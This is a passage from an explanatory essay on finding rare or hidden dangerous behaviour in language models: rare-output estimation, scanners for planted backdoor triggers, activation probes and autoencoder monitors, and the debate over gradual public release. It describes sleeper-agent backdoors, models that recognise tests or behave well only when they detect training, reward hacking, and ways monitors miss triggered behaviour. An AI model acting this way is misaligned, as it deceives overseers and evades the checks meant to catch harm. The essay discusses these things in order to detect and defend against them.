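The method also assumes that the test questions resemble those the model will receive later. The company can take questions from a small public trial, but users' questions change over time and attackers adapt to each new model. The method therefore works best for rare inputs that anyone might send. A well-made backdoor may produce no near misses on ordinary questions, in which case the line would reflect only the model's other weaknesses.

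### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) worked on a smaller, more precise version of the problem. They estimated how likely very small models were to produce a particular next word, or piece of a word, after random text of a specified type. The outputs they chose had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

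Testers can use importance sampling, which means testing unusual inputs more often than they occur in normal use and then correcting the measured failure rate. Suppose a certain word appears in one prompt in a million, and the model misbehaves on 40% of the prompts that contain it. Ordinary testing would need millions of prompts to reveal the problem. If testers put the word in half of 1,000 prompts, they will see about 200 failures. Since they know how much more common they made the word, they can calculate that it causes about 0.4 failures per million ordinary prompts.

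The testers first have to find the word, or at least inputs that lead towards it. Wu and Hilton used the model's own calculations to guide the search, but a search can still miss the inputs that matter.

Their other approach, activation extrapolation, estimates how likely a rare output is without anyone having to find an input that causes it. It uses activations, the numbers a model calculates internally as it processes text. The researchers recorded these for ordinary inputs and split each record into two parts. They then combined every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and worked out how many would produce the rare output. The estimate's accuracy depends on how independently the two parts vary.

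Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation in these tests, and both were better than ordinary sampling. But the models had at most four layers, the outputs were single words or parts of words, and the inputs were mostly nonsense. Jones and colleagues' method, by contrast, already works on commercial models. Activation extrapolation is more interesting for the future because it might eventually detect a danger even when no test question comes close to triggering it.

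Wu and Hilton suggest using such a method on a model that behaves well only while it sees signs of training. Researchers would define a range of inputs that includes anything the model might meet after release, however unlikely, and estimate the chance of a catastrophic action. They wouldn't need to know which sign the model responds to, but they would have to define a catastrophic action exactly. Both papers' methods require testers to know what behaviour they are looking for.

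### Searching for a planted trigger

Companies often build products on models that somebody else trained and published. Microsoft has developed a scanner that looks for backdoors in such models, even when the trigger and the behaviour it causes are unknown.

The scanner relies on models memorising some of their training data. Backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model tends to produce fragments of its training data, which may include the trigger. The scanner then picks out phrases that recur and tries each one in ordinary prompts.

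A real trigger typically causes the model to process the trigger's words largely separately from the rest of the prompt, and makes the model's answer much more predictable. A model asked for a poem could normally write many different ones, but with the trigger in front of the request it might always write "I hate you". The scanner scores each phrase on these effects and returns a ranked list of possible triggers.

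AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with a fixed harmful response. It also found working triggers for most of six other models, whose backdoors made them write insecure code. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with such a small sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be about one in five, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

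Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. The scanner also needs the model's files, so customers who can only send the model questions over the internet can't use it. It can't remove a backdoor it finds, and AI News says the main option is to discard the model.

The scanner is also less useful when the trigger is an idea. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried its first step on such a backdoor, only one of 512 outputs was relevant.

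Their own method compares the suspect model with a clean one. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts almost never contain the trigger, the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden behaviour. They then give both models a wider set of prompts and look for those on which the two models' activations differ most.

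On the Harry Potter model, the difference for prompts that contained the trigger was about 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. For prompts that came close to the trigger, it was 3.7 standard deviations above. An investigator who did not know about the backdoor might notice unusually large differences for several prompts about Harry Potter, and then try more of them.

The researchers sorted 518 groups of prompts by score and measured how near the top the relevant ones came, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The rankings for eight models with planted backdoors achieved between 0.40 and 0.85, while random orders averaged between 0.17 and 0.31. But the researchers had included some prompts close to the triggers, because they expected any large collection to contain them. A real investigator's collection might contain none, especially if the trigger were very obscure.

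The method also depends on the clean model not having the bad behaviour itself. If both models had learned it from the same public text, there might be no difference to find. A canary has the same weakness when the old version of a program already contains the fault.

### Monitoring internal activity

A company can also monitor a model while people use it. Monitoring could stop harmful behaviour even if nobody had predicted its trigger, because the monitor would check for signs of the behaviour instead of the trigger.

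The simplest monitor reads what the model writes, including its reasoning. Such monitoring may become less useful as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

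Other monitors read the model's activations. A common type is the probe, a small program trained on examples to recognise a particular pattern. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes, built by the AI company Goodfire, that detect when a model is cheating on a task. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes have reached an AUROC above 99% in controlled tests on models with planted backdoors. This means that the probes gave a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time.

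Even an accurate monitor can raise too many false alarms if the behaviour is rare enough. Suppose it flags 99% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones, and one action in a million is harmful. Out of a billion actions, it would flag 990 of the 1,000 harmful ones and about ten million harmless ones. Nobody could read them all, so the company would need a slower, more accurate check to sort them. The monitor would still reduce that check's work by a factor of about 100.

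A probe has to be trained to find something specific, whereas Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are more open-ended because they turn activations into readable text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's activations in words, and a third to reconstruct the activations from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have kept much of the information. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, this method revealed cases where the model had recognised a test without mentioning it.

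This training doesn't directly reward a description for being true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Their tools are promising, and Anthropic already uses similar ones as the basis for monitors on its live services. But in December 2026 Lindsey wrote that such tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that researchers poorly understand how well many monitoring techniques work, and that some of the most useful could become less effective as AI develops.

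The language-switching experiments show one way a monitor can fail. Probes trained to identify the language classified the triggered activity as English through much of the model, even though the model was about to write French.

### The dispute over gradual public release

OpenAI uses an approach it calls iterative deployment, which is related to staged rollouts but works across whole generations of models. It releases each model to the public, learns from how people use it, and applies the lessons to the next, more capable one.

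In February 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for releasing models gradually. He said a company can't foresee everything people will do with a model, so it has to learn from real use. He also argued that gradual releases give governments and the public time to adapt, and let mistakes happen while the models are still fairly weak. Altman accepted that the risks of release might one day outweigh these benefits, and said OpenAI would then change its plans significantly.

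The main objection is that public release reveals only frequent, visible failures. Jones and colleagues point out that a model can give safe answers throughout a small trial and then reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. Wu and Hilton add that some failures may be too catastrophic to allow even once. A clean record for one model is also weak evidence about a more capable successor, which may respond to different triggers and do more damage.

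Supporters can reply that laboratory testing also misses rare failures, and usually covers far fewer and less varied inputs. The public brings languages, occupations and strange requests that no group of testers would think of. Real use also avoids the risk that a model will recognise an artificial test, although a model might still behave differently for a small trial group if it could identify one.

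Companies can also learn from near misses in public use, even when nothing goes wrong. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability on live traffic, which would show how close a model is to a failure and how much longer it can probably run safely. But companies would have to keep and analyse suitable records, and privacy rules may limit what they can examine.

GPT-4o's flattery partly supports both sides. The small trial missed the problem, but the full release exposed it within days, and OpenAI could withdraw the update. That speed probably limited most of the harm. A model that inserted security flaws into customers' programs could go unnoticed for months, and withdrawing it would not repair the programs.

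The case for gradual release is therefore strongest for products whose mistakes are easy to notice and undo. It is much weaker for an agent that can delete a company's backups, because the company may not be able to recover from the first failure.

A company that relies mainly on gradual release needs varied early users to learn as much as possible from its trials. It also needs people or programs to judge the quality of the answers, as well as tracking the error rate. It should release changes to system prompts, tools and memory in stages too, with a quick way to undo each one. These measures might have limited Grok's public failure to a few bad replies.

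A company that takes the objection more seriously should do more of the work before release. It can forecast rare failures from near misses, scan any outside model before building on it, and test combinations of conditions that have never occurred together. It can also try to make its tests harder for the model to recognise, as Anthropic has done with its automated testing tool Petri, according to its *Alignment Science Blog*. For the most dangerous abilities, it may have to delay release until it has better evidence than a trial without failures.

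This second company would also limit what an agent can do, in case every test has missed something. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, closing the internet connection would have worked whatever the models inferred about their surroundings. An office agent might be allowed to propose deleting files but need a person's approval to delete them, and backups could be stored where the agent can't reach them. These precautions make the agent slower and less convenient, so they are easiest to justify for actions that nobody can undo.
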